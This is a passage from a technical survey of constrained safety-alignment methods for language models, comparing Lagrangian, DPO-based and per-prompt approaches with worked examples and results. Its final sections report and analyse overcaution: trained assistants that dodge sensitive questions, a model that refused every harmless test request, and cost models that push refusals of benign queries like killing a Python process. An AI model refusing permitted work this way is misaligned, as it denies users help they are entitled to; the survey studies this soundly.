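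Suppose again that training can reach only three models, with average reward and cost of (2, 2), (0.8, 0) and (0, −2), and that the budget is zero. Without the KL penalty, the dual function is the largest of 2 − 2λ, 0.8 and 2λ. Its minimum is 1.0, at λ = 0.5, but the best model within the budget has a reward of 0.8, so the duality gap is 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues study this gap in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (NeurIPS 2025). Three of the six authors also worked on MoCAN. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, their method extends the one-shot approach to several rounds, so that λ can be adjusted to the models learned in training. Like MoCAN, it requires a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. The guarantees assume that the gap due to limited parameters is bounded and that the dual function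 has enough curvature. Repeating the training gives up part of the one-shot method's saving in computation.

### Training for helpfulness, then for safety

The formula for the best model also splits into two factors:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β)

Multiplying the reference model by the first factor and rescaling gives π_r, the best model for helpfulness alone. Multiplying π_r by exp(−c/(β/λ)) and rescaling again gives the constrained optimum. This is also the best model for the reward −c when π_r is the reference model and the KL penalty has strength β/λ. A developer can therefore run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then run it again on the safety pairs, starting from the model the first run produced.

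In the three-response example, training for helpfulness alone gives probabilities of 0.665 for the harmful answer, 0.245 for the careful one and 0.090 for the refusal. At λ = 0.228, their safety factors are 0.634, 1.256 and 1.982. Multiplying each probability by its factor and rescaling gives 0.465, 0.339 and 0.197, the same probabilities as solving the constrained problem directly.

Wachi and colleagues built the method SACPO on this idea in 2024. It needs two DPO runs and no reward or cost model, but it doesn't find λ, so the developer has to choose it. The released model used β/λ = 0.025, or λ = 4 if β is 0.1. SACPO has theoretical bounds, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* points out that they include the distance between the chosen λ and the right one, which could be any size. A variant called P-SACPO has no guarantee.

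Primal-dual DPO, from the same 2025 paper, reaches nearly the same place by another route. Its derivation solves the closed form for the cost instead of the reward:

c = (r − β · log(π/π₀)) / λ, plus a constant for each prompt

It then replaces r with β · log(π_r/π₀), using a model already trained on the helpfulness pairs. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons of harm gives a loss that one can train on directly. (MODPO, a method for weighted sums of objectives, uses a similar rearrangement.)

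The paper presents this as a new objective, but π₀ cancels, which leaves

−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(safer)/π_r(safer)) − log(π(more harmful)/π_r(more harmful))])

This is the DPO loss on safety pairs with π_r as the reference model and a KL strength of β/λ. For a fixed λ, primal-dual DPO and the second step of SACPO therefore train on the same loss. The paper reports better results than SACPO, which must come from settings such as λ, the learning rate or the starting weights.

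The main addition is a rule for updating λ. After each DPO run, the algorithm draws new responses from the current model and asks people several times whether each one is safe. The share of "unsafe" answers estimates σ(c), and inverting σ gives an estimate of the cost c. The proof shows that the reward loss and the budget violation both approach zero as the number of rounds, samples and labels increases, if the stored preferences cover enough of the possible responses. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds.

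Most of the experiments used a simpler version with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. They started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B and used the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models for scoring. The fixed-λ models scored worse than Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts but better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The TruthfulQA scores also measure reward and cost, not truthfulness. The fixed-λ version ran on a single 96 GB processor, while Beaver-v3 needed eight 80 GB processors.

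An adaptive version continued training the λ = 2 model for 20 steps, which took less than an hour on four processors. It used Safe RLHF's unified cost model to score new responses and update λ, so it isn't purely offline. The paper's test of different budgets raises doubts about its claim of a significant improvement. At the chosen budget of 1.495, the adaptive model had an average reward of −9.96 and an average cost of 3.05. The fixed λ = 3 model, with the same scoring models and test prompts, had a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60, which is better on both. Raising the budget from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the adaptive model's reward by 5.7 points. Either the tables contain an error or the adaptive version is very unstable.

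### Removing unsafe responses altogether

SafeDPO goes back to the condition that Dai and colleagues gave up as too hard, a cost of zero or less for every response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, set the reward of any unsafe response to minus infinity. The best model is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) for safe responses, and 0 for unsafe ones

The formula has no multiplier because, under it, no amount of helpfulness makes an unsafe response acceptable. This result requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt, which is reasonable because the model can usually refuse.

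Training uses helpfulness pairs in which annotators have also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The method changes the pairs by a simple rule and then runs DPO:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Kim and colleagues add one optional setting, a margin Δ that pushes the model toward a larger gap in probability between safe and unsafe responses. In theory, Δ doesn't change the optimum, since the ideal gap is already infinite. Values from 0 to 20 gave similar safety, though a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

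The swapping matters, because a model trained with DPO after deleting every pair with an unsafe winner gave safe responses to only 26.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, a benchmark of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The model trained with SafeDPO gave safe responses to all of them, but it also refused more harmless requests than models trained with the other methods. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

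| Method | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO refused about 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with about 8 for Safe RLHF. SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both measures, but by only two or three prompts.

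Five people also rated responses to 100 test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, practically equal to Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The model before preference training was far less safe, at 0.43, but more helpful, at 0.868. Matching Safe RLHF is a strong result because SafeDPO trains only one network. However, the comparison used Kim and colleagues' own training run of Safe RLHF, not the three-round Beaver-v3.

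*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* reports much weaker results for SafeDPO, but its authors skipped the supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues did first.

SafeDPO's guarantee that unsafe responses get zero probability depends on correct safety labels and a network that can represent the optimal policy. Annotators don't always agree on whether an exchange is safe, and one wrong label can make a good answer the loser of its pair, however much more helpful it is.

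### Guarantees with several preference sources

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, ask how much a developer can guarantee from a fixed set of comparisons. Two groups of people compare the same pairs of responses, and the developer tries to maximize the first group's average reward while keeping the average reward of the second, protected group above a minimum. Treating the protected group's reward as a negative cost gives the same constrained problem as before.

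The method fits a scoring model to each group's comparisons and then minimizes the dual function g(λ). Because the slope of g changes in only one direction as λ rises, the algorithm can find λ by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the required minimum by ε, a margin for possible error in the protected group's scores that is calculated from the amount of data. With high probability, the resulting model meets the true minimum. If the data can't support this guarantee, the algorithm stops and reports that.

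The assumptions are strict. The scores must be linear functions of known features, the reference model must give every response nonzero probability, and the algorithm must calculate averages exactly. Latham and Moharrami say exact averages are a substantial assumption for unrestricted text. The guarantee also covers only the average over a known set of prompts. It requires a meaningful zero for the protected group's reward, which comparisons don't provide.

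The basic error bound grows roughly as e^(2B), where B limits the size of the scoring model's coefficients, so the factor is about 7 at B = 1. In the paper's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF data, the largest fitted value was about 116, which makes the bound useless there. The paper also gives a refined bound, but the experiment didn't test the guarantee.

That experiment only shifted probability between two stored responses to each prompt and didn't train a language model. Safety was the goal and helpfulness was the constraint. The fitted helpfulness score rose from −0.89 to −0.65 on the training prompts, almost exactly the required level, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Latham and Moharrami didn't compare the method with Safe RLHF. Their work is most useful for showing what a real guarantee would require.

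### What stored data can miss

Cost estimates based on the reference model's responses become less reliable as training moves the model further from the reference. With n responses to a prompt, reweighting can't represent a model whose KL divergence from the reference is above log n, which is about 4.85 for 128 responses. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1, as in Safe RLHF, which makes the weights change enormously with even modest gaps in the combined score. Their estimates for each prompt therefore depended mostly on the few highest-scoring responses.

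They found that the estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large safety margins. A small sample probably contains few very safe responses, so the search has to raise λ further to reach the margin. Overestimating λ makes the model safer than intended but less helpful.

The opposite error, underestimating the cost, is more dangerous. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, and the combined score of that response is 1 higher than that of any other. A sample of 128 responses would miss it about 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would give the harmful response about 96% of the time. If that response has a cost of 10 and every other response has a cost of −3, a sample that missed it would give an estimated average cost of −3, while the true average would be about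 9.4. DPO on stored pairs may never push the model that far, but if it does, the estimate will not show it.

Scores computed from a model's probabilities add their own noise. Huang and colleagues found that PeCAN's scores matched people's judgements less well than those of the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. Small shifts in token probabilities also add up over a long response. If DPO makes each token of a 300-token answer 3% less likely for reasons unrelated to quality, the answer's score falls by about 0.9 at β = 0.1. The scores would then imply a preference of about 71%, instead of 50%, for an equally good answer whose score had not shifted.

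SACPO and primal-dual DPO also depend on a helpfulness model, π_r, in this way, but the published tests may not reveal the problem. In the primal-dual DPO experiments, training π_r on only 1% of the helpfulness pairs, about 270, lowered the final model's reward from 0.14 to −0.69, while its average cost improved from −10.60 to −12.12. At λ = 3, the safety pairs evidently had most of the influence on the final model, so the scores would have been similar even with a poor measure of helpfulness.

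The most serious limitation of a fixed dataset is that it lacks examples of new kinds of harm that appear during training. Safe RLHF found such harms by attacking the model from each round. Relabelling stored pairs for a different λ changes which answer is preferred but adds no new answers. This may partly explain why Beaver-v3 scored better than primal-dual DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, although Beaver-v3 also had more data and computation.

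Sampling from the new model and scoring the results with an existing cost model helps only with harms that the cost model already detects. The primal-dual DPO paper also proposes an algorithm that seeks out responses the data covers poorly and collects new human comparisons of them. The algorithm's guarantee no longer depends on how well the original data covers the possible responses, but the algorithm requires the repeated sampling and labelling that offline methods are meant to avoid.

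## Limits on average cost versus limits on every prompt

Safe RLHF and most of the offline methods limit the average cost over all prompts and responses. A model can stay within this limit by giving very safe answers to some requests and harmful answers to others. A developer can prevent this by applying the limit to each prompt or to each response.

| Limit | Condition | Multiplier in the ideal solution |
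|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | The average of c over all prompts and responses is at most b | One λ for everything |
| Per-prompt | For each prompt, the average of c over the model's responses is at most b | A separate λ for each prompt |
| Per-response | c is at most b for every response the model can give | No finite λ |

A model that meets the per-response limit also meets the per-prompt limit, and one that meets the per-prompt limit also meets the expected-cost limit, but neither implication holds in reverse.

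### How safe answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem safety compensation. In its example, a model gives one response to each of two prompts, and the costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on the average. But on Safe RLHF's scale, a cost of 5 means a 99% chance that annotators would call the second response unsafe.

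Harmless prompts in the training mix therefore loosen an average limit. In the earlier three-response example, the limit required λ = 0.228 and left the harmful answer at 0.465. Suppose that a share q of the training prompts are harmless and that every answer to them costs −3. Training for reward alone gives the dangerous prompt an average cost of 0.82, so the overall average is

0.82 · (1 − q) − 3q

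This is negative once q exceeds about 0.21. If a quarter of the prompts are harmless, λ falls to zero and the probability of the harmful answer rises to 0.665, the same as with no constraint. A per-prompt limit would keep λ at 0.228 for the dangerous prompt, whatever else was in the batch.

Even with a per-prompt limit, the harmful answer keeps a probability of 0.465, because refusals with a cost of −3 offset harmful answers to the same prompt. Only a per-response limit removes the harmful answer.

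Peng and colleagues looked for compensation in real training runs. They built three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above zero, near zero and below zero, and trained on each set with five random seeds. On the set that started below zero, nearly half of Alpaca's responses were unsafe, and training with an average limit made the model no safer. They also report that about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few under their own method. They chose the prompts to produce these starting points, so the runs show that compensation can happen but not how often it would happen with an ordinary mix of prompts.

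### RePO: a floor under each cost

Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · E[max(c, 0)]

In the two-prompt example, the floored costs are 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the very safe first answer no longer makes up for the second. The floored average is zero only if no response has a cost above zero. The paper's abstract describes this as a limit on every prompt, but the formal condition applies to every response, like the strict condition Dai and colleagues started with.

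At each step, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm sorts them into safe ones (cost of zero or less) and unsafe ones. The update optimizes only reward for the safe responses, and Safe RLHF's mixture of reward and cost for the unsafe ones.

Sorting the responses is necessary because PPO measures advantages relative to an expected value. If a response has a cost of 3 when the expected cost was 6, its cost advantage is negative even though the response is unsafe. Flooring the advantage at zero would remove the penalty from that response.

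The penalty then changes according to

λ(new) = min(λ + α · average of max(c, 0), λ_max)

The floored average is never negative, so λ never falls. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues started λ at 1, set the step size α to 0.1 and capped λ at 15. In the two-prompt example, each update would add 0.25 to λ. Safe RLHF's rule would lower λ instead, because the plain average is under budget.

In the three-response example, the scores under RePO are 2 − 2λ for the harmful answer, 1 for the careful answer and 0 for the refusal. With β = 1, raising λ has this effect:

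| λ | Harmful | Careful | Refusal | Average floored cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.07 |
| 5 | < 0.001 | 0.731 | 0.269 | < 0.001 |

The probabilities approach 0, 0.731 and 0.269. SafeDPO is designed to reach the same distribution. The careful answer remains more likely than the refusal because the floor counts costs below zero as zero. The stricter limit reduces the average reward minus the KL penalty to 0.21 in this example, compared with 1.21 under the average limit.

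### Why no finite multiplier is enough

Finding λ with the dual function relies on strong duality, meaning there is no duality gap. For an average limit, Chittepu and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which requires some model to have an average cost strictly below the budget. RePO's limit can never meet this condition, because the average of max(c, 0) can't be less than zero. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality very likely fails for strict limits, which is one reason they use a penalty that only grows.

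That conclusion seems too strong for the ideal case. Strong duality can hold without Slater's condition. In the three-response example the dual function is

g(λ) = log((exp(2 − 2λ) + e + 1) / 3)

It falls from 1.31 at λ = 0 to 0.45 at λ = 1 and 0.25 at λ = 2, and it approaches 0.21, the best objective within the strict limit. There is therefore no duality gap, but no finite λ reaches the minimum. As the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, the KL penalty's push to raise it grows without bound, so any finite λ leaves that probability above zero.

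Two practical problems remain. A real network can still have a duality gap, as in the earlier example with only three reachable models, and updates that raise and lower λ have no equilibrium to converge to.

The cap on λ may therefore matter more than the update rule. Alpaca-7B's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and the floored average must be at least as high. If costs stayed at that level, λ would rise by at least 0.62 per update and reach its cap of 15 within 23 updates. Costs fall during training, but λ never decreases.

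Errors in the cost model also push λ up. Suppose every response has a true cost of −1, but the cost model scores half of them +1 and the other half −3. The errors cancel in a plain average, which is still −1, but the floored average is 0.5 even though the language model is entirely safe. If the cost model keeps flagging a few responses, λ reaches its cap given enough training, and the final penalty is whatever cap the developer chose.

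### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues compared RePO on Alpaca-7B with the released models from Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) and SACPO, the two-step DPO method. The first-round Safe RLHF scoring models produced the values in the reward and cost columns.

| Model | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
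| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was −12.50, far below its limit of zero, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. On a newer model, Llama 3.2-3B, its average cost was −6.92 and 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO's average cost on that model was −12.43, and 8.5% of its responses were unsafe.

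The cost-model figures favor RePO and Safe RLHF because both were trained with the cost model used in the test. SACPO, which was trained without a cost model, did worse than Safe RLHF according to the cost model but better according to GPT-4. RePO came first on both measures.

The judge for the GPT-4 column was the later GPT-4o, and most of its prompts came from four other datasets, so the two columns of safe responses aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. It was also instructed to reward helpfulness, as in Safe RLHF's own evaluation, so some bare refusals may have counted as unsafe. RePO's lead of more than 12 points over SACPO is still good evidence that its gains are not only an artifact of the cost model.

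It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the floor. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the floor alone, but other settings also differed. Dai and colleagues had trained Beaver-v1 separately, and in the Llama runs, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. RePO also scaled the reward part of the update to a tenth of the cost part or less, which shifts the balance towards safety for any response that the cost model flags.

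### A floor outside the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) also uses a floor and a penalty, but it takes the average first:

maximize E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − b, 0)

In practice the objective also includes the usual KL penalty. In the two-prompt example with b = 0, the average cost of −2.5 is within the budget, so the cost penalty is zero and a low cost on one prompt can offset a high cost on the other as easily as in Safe RLHF. The paper acknowledges that this enforces safety only on average. It argues that a limit on every response would make training focus on the worst violations, which it considers brittle.

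Unlike a fixed weight on cost, this design does work with any λ that is large enough, so a developer doesn't have to find the right one. In the three-response example, any fixed λ of 0.228 or more leads to the constrained optimum, because a larger penalty has no further effect once the model's average cost is within the budget.

The paper's theorem understates the required penalty by a factor of two when rewards can be negative. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R, a penalty coefficient λ of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the budget b. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, so a model that exceeds the budget can only score higher if its extra reward is more than λ times the violation. That extra reward can be as large as 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε. For example, if R = 1, b = 0 and λ = 10, the theorem limits the violation to 0.1. Suppose one response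 has reward 1 and cost 0.15, and the other has reward −1 and cost 0. After the penalty, the first scores −0.5 and the second scores −1, so the first wins with a violation of 0.15. The correction only doubles the required λ, and the researchers choose a moderate λ by experiment instead of using the formula.

CS-RLHF also limits how much low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones, because its cost model is a classifier that outputs a probability from 0 to 1. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of responses can have a probability of 0.5 or higher. Safe RLHF's scores have no lower bound, so one response with a cost of −100 can offset 20 responses with a cost of 5.

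In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to bypass the model's safety training, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 677 times and lost 455. On helpfulness, it won 602 and lost 503. These gains are moderate, and CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### A limit that holds with high confidence

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, called HC-RLHF, addresses a different weakness. A developer only sees the average cost on a sample of prompts, and the true average may be higher. HC-RLHF therefore sets aside some prompts for a final test. It computes an upper bound on the average cost,

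sample mean + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the m test costs and t depends on the chosen risk of error δ. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the original one.

The chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ. This assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that the cost model's scores are correct.

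This guarantee accounts for sampling error, which is small with a few thousand prompts, but it doesn't prevent safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average cost is −2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4000, or about −2.35. The model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe.

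The limit during training is stricter, partly by accident. Training requires the mean plus K standard deviations to be within the limit, and K is larger than the final test needs, to make that test easier to pass. With batches of 128, for instance, the published formula gives K ≈ 0.5, so the model above would score −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25 and fail. Penalizing the standard deviation discourages a mixture of very safe and very unsafe answers, but unusually low costs also raise the standard deviation. With K = 0.5, once a response's cost is more than two standard deviations below the mean, training starts to penalize it for being safer.

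In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would go 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. However, every trained model passed the final test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting an unsafe one. In a single run on Llama 3.2-3B at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

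### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A developer may care most about the worst responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses stay below, so Q(0.95) marks the start of the worst 5%. If the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile, the reference costs are said to dominate. Their method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), requires

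∫ w(q) · max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q₀ belongs to the reference model, κ is the required improvement, and the weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts.

The weights are useful because they can stop low costs from offsetting high ones. With equal weights, two equally likely costs of −10 and 5 average to −2.5. If the weights instead rise in proportion to the quantile level q, the lower half of the distribution gets a quarter of the total weight and the upper half gets three quarters, so the weighted cost is −2.5 + 3.75 = 1.25. Another option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the costs above a chosen quantile.

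But the floor in the formula weakens the constraint. Suppose half of the reference model's responses cost 0 and half cost 5, and training changes these to −25 and 8. With equal weights, the improvement in the lower half adds 12.5 to the integral and the worsening in the upper half adds nothing, so the model meets a requirement of κ = 10 while its worst responses become more harmful. The paper's guarantee is therefore an improvement of κ minus whatever got worse. The researchers say the worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training.

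If no quantile gets worse, the version with equal weights only requires an average cost at least κ below the reference model's, which is an ordinary average limit. Any benefit over Safe RLHF should therefore come from giving more weight to the high-cost tail. The results on Qwen2.5-3B mostly fit this. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 97% for CVaR, 94% to 96% for four other versions that emphasize high costs, and 92% for equal weights. A version that uses a single quantile reached only 88% and varied widely between runs. The paper claims that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than the baselines, but the equal-weight and single-quantile versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF.

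GPT-4o-mini compared RAD's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. The CVaR version of RAD won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%. The best-balanced version, which uses exponentially rising weights, won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. The rest were ties. These gains are small, and the CVaR version scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

RAD pools the costs of all prompts before comparing quantiles. If a dangerous prompt swapped its costs for another prompt's higher ones, the pooled distribution would stay the same. So RAD can limit how many responses are very harmful overall, but not how harmful the responses to any particular prompt are.

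### A multiplier for every training example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) protect individual prompts in *Every Sample Counts* by giving each training example its own multiplier. They use supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples are fixed, so a multiplier can be stored for each one. In their safety task, the model should stay close to a helpful model on ordinary instructions. The model's probability of giving a refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. These probabilities are computed directly from the model, so training doesn't need a cost model or sampled responses.

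With separate multipliers, an easy example no longer affects the pressure on a hard one. Let v be the amount by which an example violates its limit, which is negative when the example is within it. An ordinary Lagrangian weights that example's constraint by its multiplier λ alone. Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, in which the weight is

max(λ + 2αv, 0)

for a fixed α, so larger violations get extra weight immediately. If α = 1 and λ = 0.5, an example that violates its limit by 0.2 gets a weight of 0.9, and one that is inside its limit by 0.3 gets zero.

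The extra term can also close a duality gap. In the example with three reachable models, whose average reward and cost were (2, 2), (0.8, 0) and (0, −2), no fixed λ selected the middle one. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the augmented Lagrangian is −1.0, 0.8 and 0.125 for the three models, so maximizing it selects the middle one.

On the safety task, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with separate limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The separate limits also kept the model closer to the helpful one. On a task of ranking search passages, Hounie and colleagues found that tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty reduced typical violations but barely changed the largest ones. This is the best evidence in these studies against simply setting a stricter average limit, though it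 comes from a ranking model, not a chat model.

When every example has its own limit, one mislabelled prompt can impose a requirement that conflicts with all the others. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each limit to loosen, but add a penalty for doing so. When they lowered the penalty, the model stayed closer to the helpful model, but the share of harmless answers on a separate test fell from 96% to 77% and then 60%. The method enforces limits only on the training examples. In their experiments the benefits carried over to test prompts, but they don't prove how far this extends.

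In reinforcement learning, a separate multiplier for each prompt would be harder to use. The algorithm would have to estimate each prompt's average cost from the few responses it samples, and many prompts appear only a few times during training.

### Llama 2's gate between two reward models

Meta used a simpler form of per-response control in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models, with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. Each response's reward was its safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* counts this among the methods that use a safety model as a constraint.

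The gate scores each response separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. It also needs no multiplier. But it doesn't enforce a limit, because it only gives unsafe responses a low score, and the trained model can still produce them with substantial probability.

The gate can also rank responses in the wrong order, because it replaces one score with another instead of subtracting a penalty. For a prompt that isn't marked as risky, an unsafe response might get its safety score of 0.14 as its reward, while a safe but useless response gets its helpfulness score of 0.05. The unsafe response then ranks higher. Rescaling the scores, as Meta did before training, doesn't fix this if it preserves their order. RePO would rank the unsafe response lower once λ was large enough.

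## Refusal as a cheap way to satisfy a harmlessness limit

A bare refusal is about the safest response a model can write, because it contains no information that could be dangerous, and it fits almost any prompt. In the earlier phishing example, the bare refusal scored higher on harmlessness than the offer of legitimate guidance, although the guidance was also safe and much more useful. A model can therefore meet a harmlessness limit by refusing more often, which is easier to learn than writing a safe and useful answer to each difficult request.

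### How many refusals a budget forces

In the example with three responses to one prompt, the harmful answer costs 2, the careful answer costs −1 and the refusal costs −3. Suppose the budget b is −2, and let f be the share of refusals. Every other response costs −1 or more, so the average cost is at least

−3f − (1 − f) = −1 − 2f

This is −2 or lower only if f is at least 1/2, so at least half of the responses must be refusals. The argument uses only the definition of an average, so no choice of λ, β or training algorithm gets around it. In general, if a refusal costs c₀ and the cheapest other response costs m, a budget b below m requires

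f ≥ (m − b) / (m − c₀)

The constrained optimum refuses more often than this minimum because the KL penalty keeps some probability on the harmful answer, and extra refusals have to offset that answer's harmfulness.

| Budget b | λ | Harmful | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 | 0.465 | 0.339 | 0.197 |
| −1 | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.370 |
| −2 | 0.825 | 0.073 | 0.318 | 0.609 |

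Tightening the budget from 0 to −2 lowers the probability of the harmful answer by 39 percentage points and raises that of the refusal by 41. The careful answer becomes slightly less likely. A budget of −3, which Safe RLHF used in its last two rounds, would require this model to refuse every time. Cost scales differ between cost models, so the same budget may not have that effect in Safe RLHF.

The argument depends on a refusal having a lower cost than any other safe response. If the careful answer also had a cost of −3, the model could meet a budget of −2 without refusing. The assumption also has to hold for each kind of prompt. Answers to ordinary questions usually have very low costs, so refusing those questions reduces the cost only slightly. Refusing a harmless question reduces the cost a lot only when the cost model wrongly scores the correct answer as harmful.

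### Evasive assistants

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022, when Bai and colleagues trained assistants with labels that marked the more harmful of two responses. These labels showed the models what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a dangerous request. An evasive answer is rarely the more harmful one, so the labels usually favored it, and the trained assistants often dodged sensitive questions.

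Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, aimed for a harmless assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests rather than evade them. A language model following written principles made the harmlessness comparisons instead of people. Anthropic also told human evaluators to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones. That instruction changes how refusals score, which undermines the assumption behind the lower bound.

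*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme form of the problem that OpenAI later encountered. After the first training run on human safety labels, the model refused every harmless request in the test set and got a "perfect" score for safety. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the comparison data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the data held three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data caused this even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

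The team repaired the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to the responses for every harmless prompt. The retrained model produced no disallowed content in a human evaluation, but it still refused 15.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.9% for a model trained only for helpfulness.

### Cost models that react to words

A cost model can also cause refusals by reacting to words instead of meaning. This may be why Safe RLHF's cost model scored two safe responses in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* as unsafe. In one, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock. The response says that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, and it scored 0.80.

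"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program. Suppose the word "kill" leads a cost model to assign a cost of 0.8 to the correct answer and −3 to a refusal. At λ = 0.825, the lower cost gives the refusal an advantage of 0.825 × 3.8, or about 3.1 points, in the combined score r − λc. Even if the correct answer has 2 more points of reward, the refusal scores 1.1 points higher. With β = 1, training then triples the odds of refusing.

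In the paper's other example, the response is a refusal. It tells a user who wants to get information out of government databases that social engineering is dangerous and unethical, and it got a cost of 0.70. If this is typical, the refusal with the lowest cost is a short one that names no danger, and training would push the model away from explaining its refusals. Two examples can't establish that this is typical.

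The paper's larger test is harder to interpret. It applied two cost models to responses to XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. For the Safe RLHF model's responses, people accepted 221 answers to harmless prompts and 179 refusals of harmful ones. The corresponding counts were only 18 and 14 for Safe RLHF's cost model, and 225 and 187 for the paper's own classifier.

If these figures are right, Safe RLHF's cost model marked almost everything as unsafe, including most correct refusals. That would go far beyond sensitivity to keywords, and refusing would not be an easy way to satisfy the harmlessness limit. But Peng and colleagues found that the first-round Safe RLHF cost model rated about 91% of that round's responses safe. A different version of the cost model or a misplaced threshold could explain the conflict. The individual examples are better evidence of keyword sensitivity than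 the totals.

### Over-refusal rates

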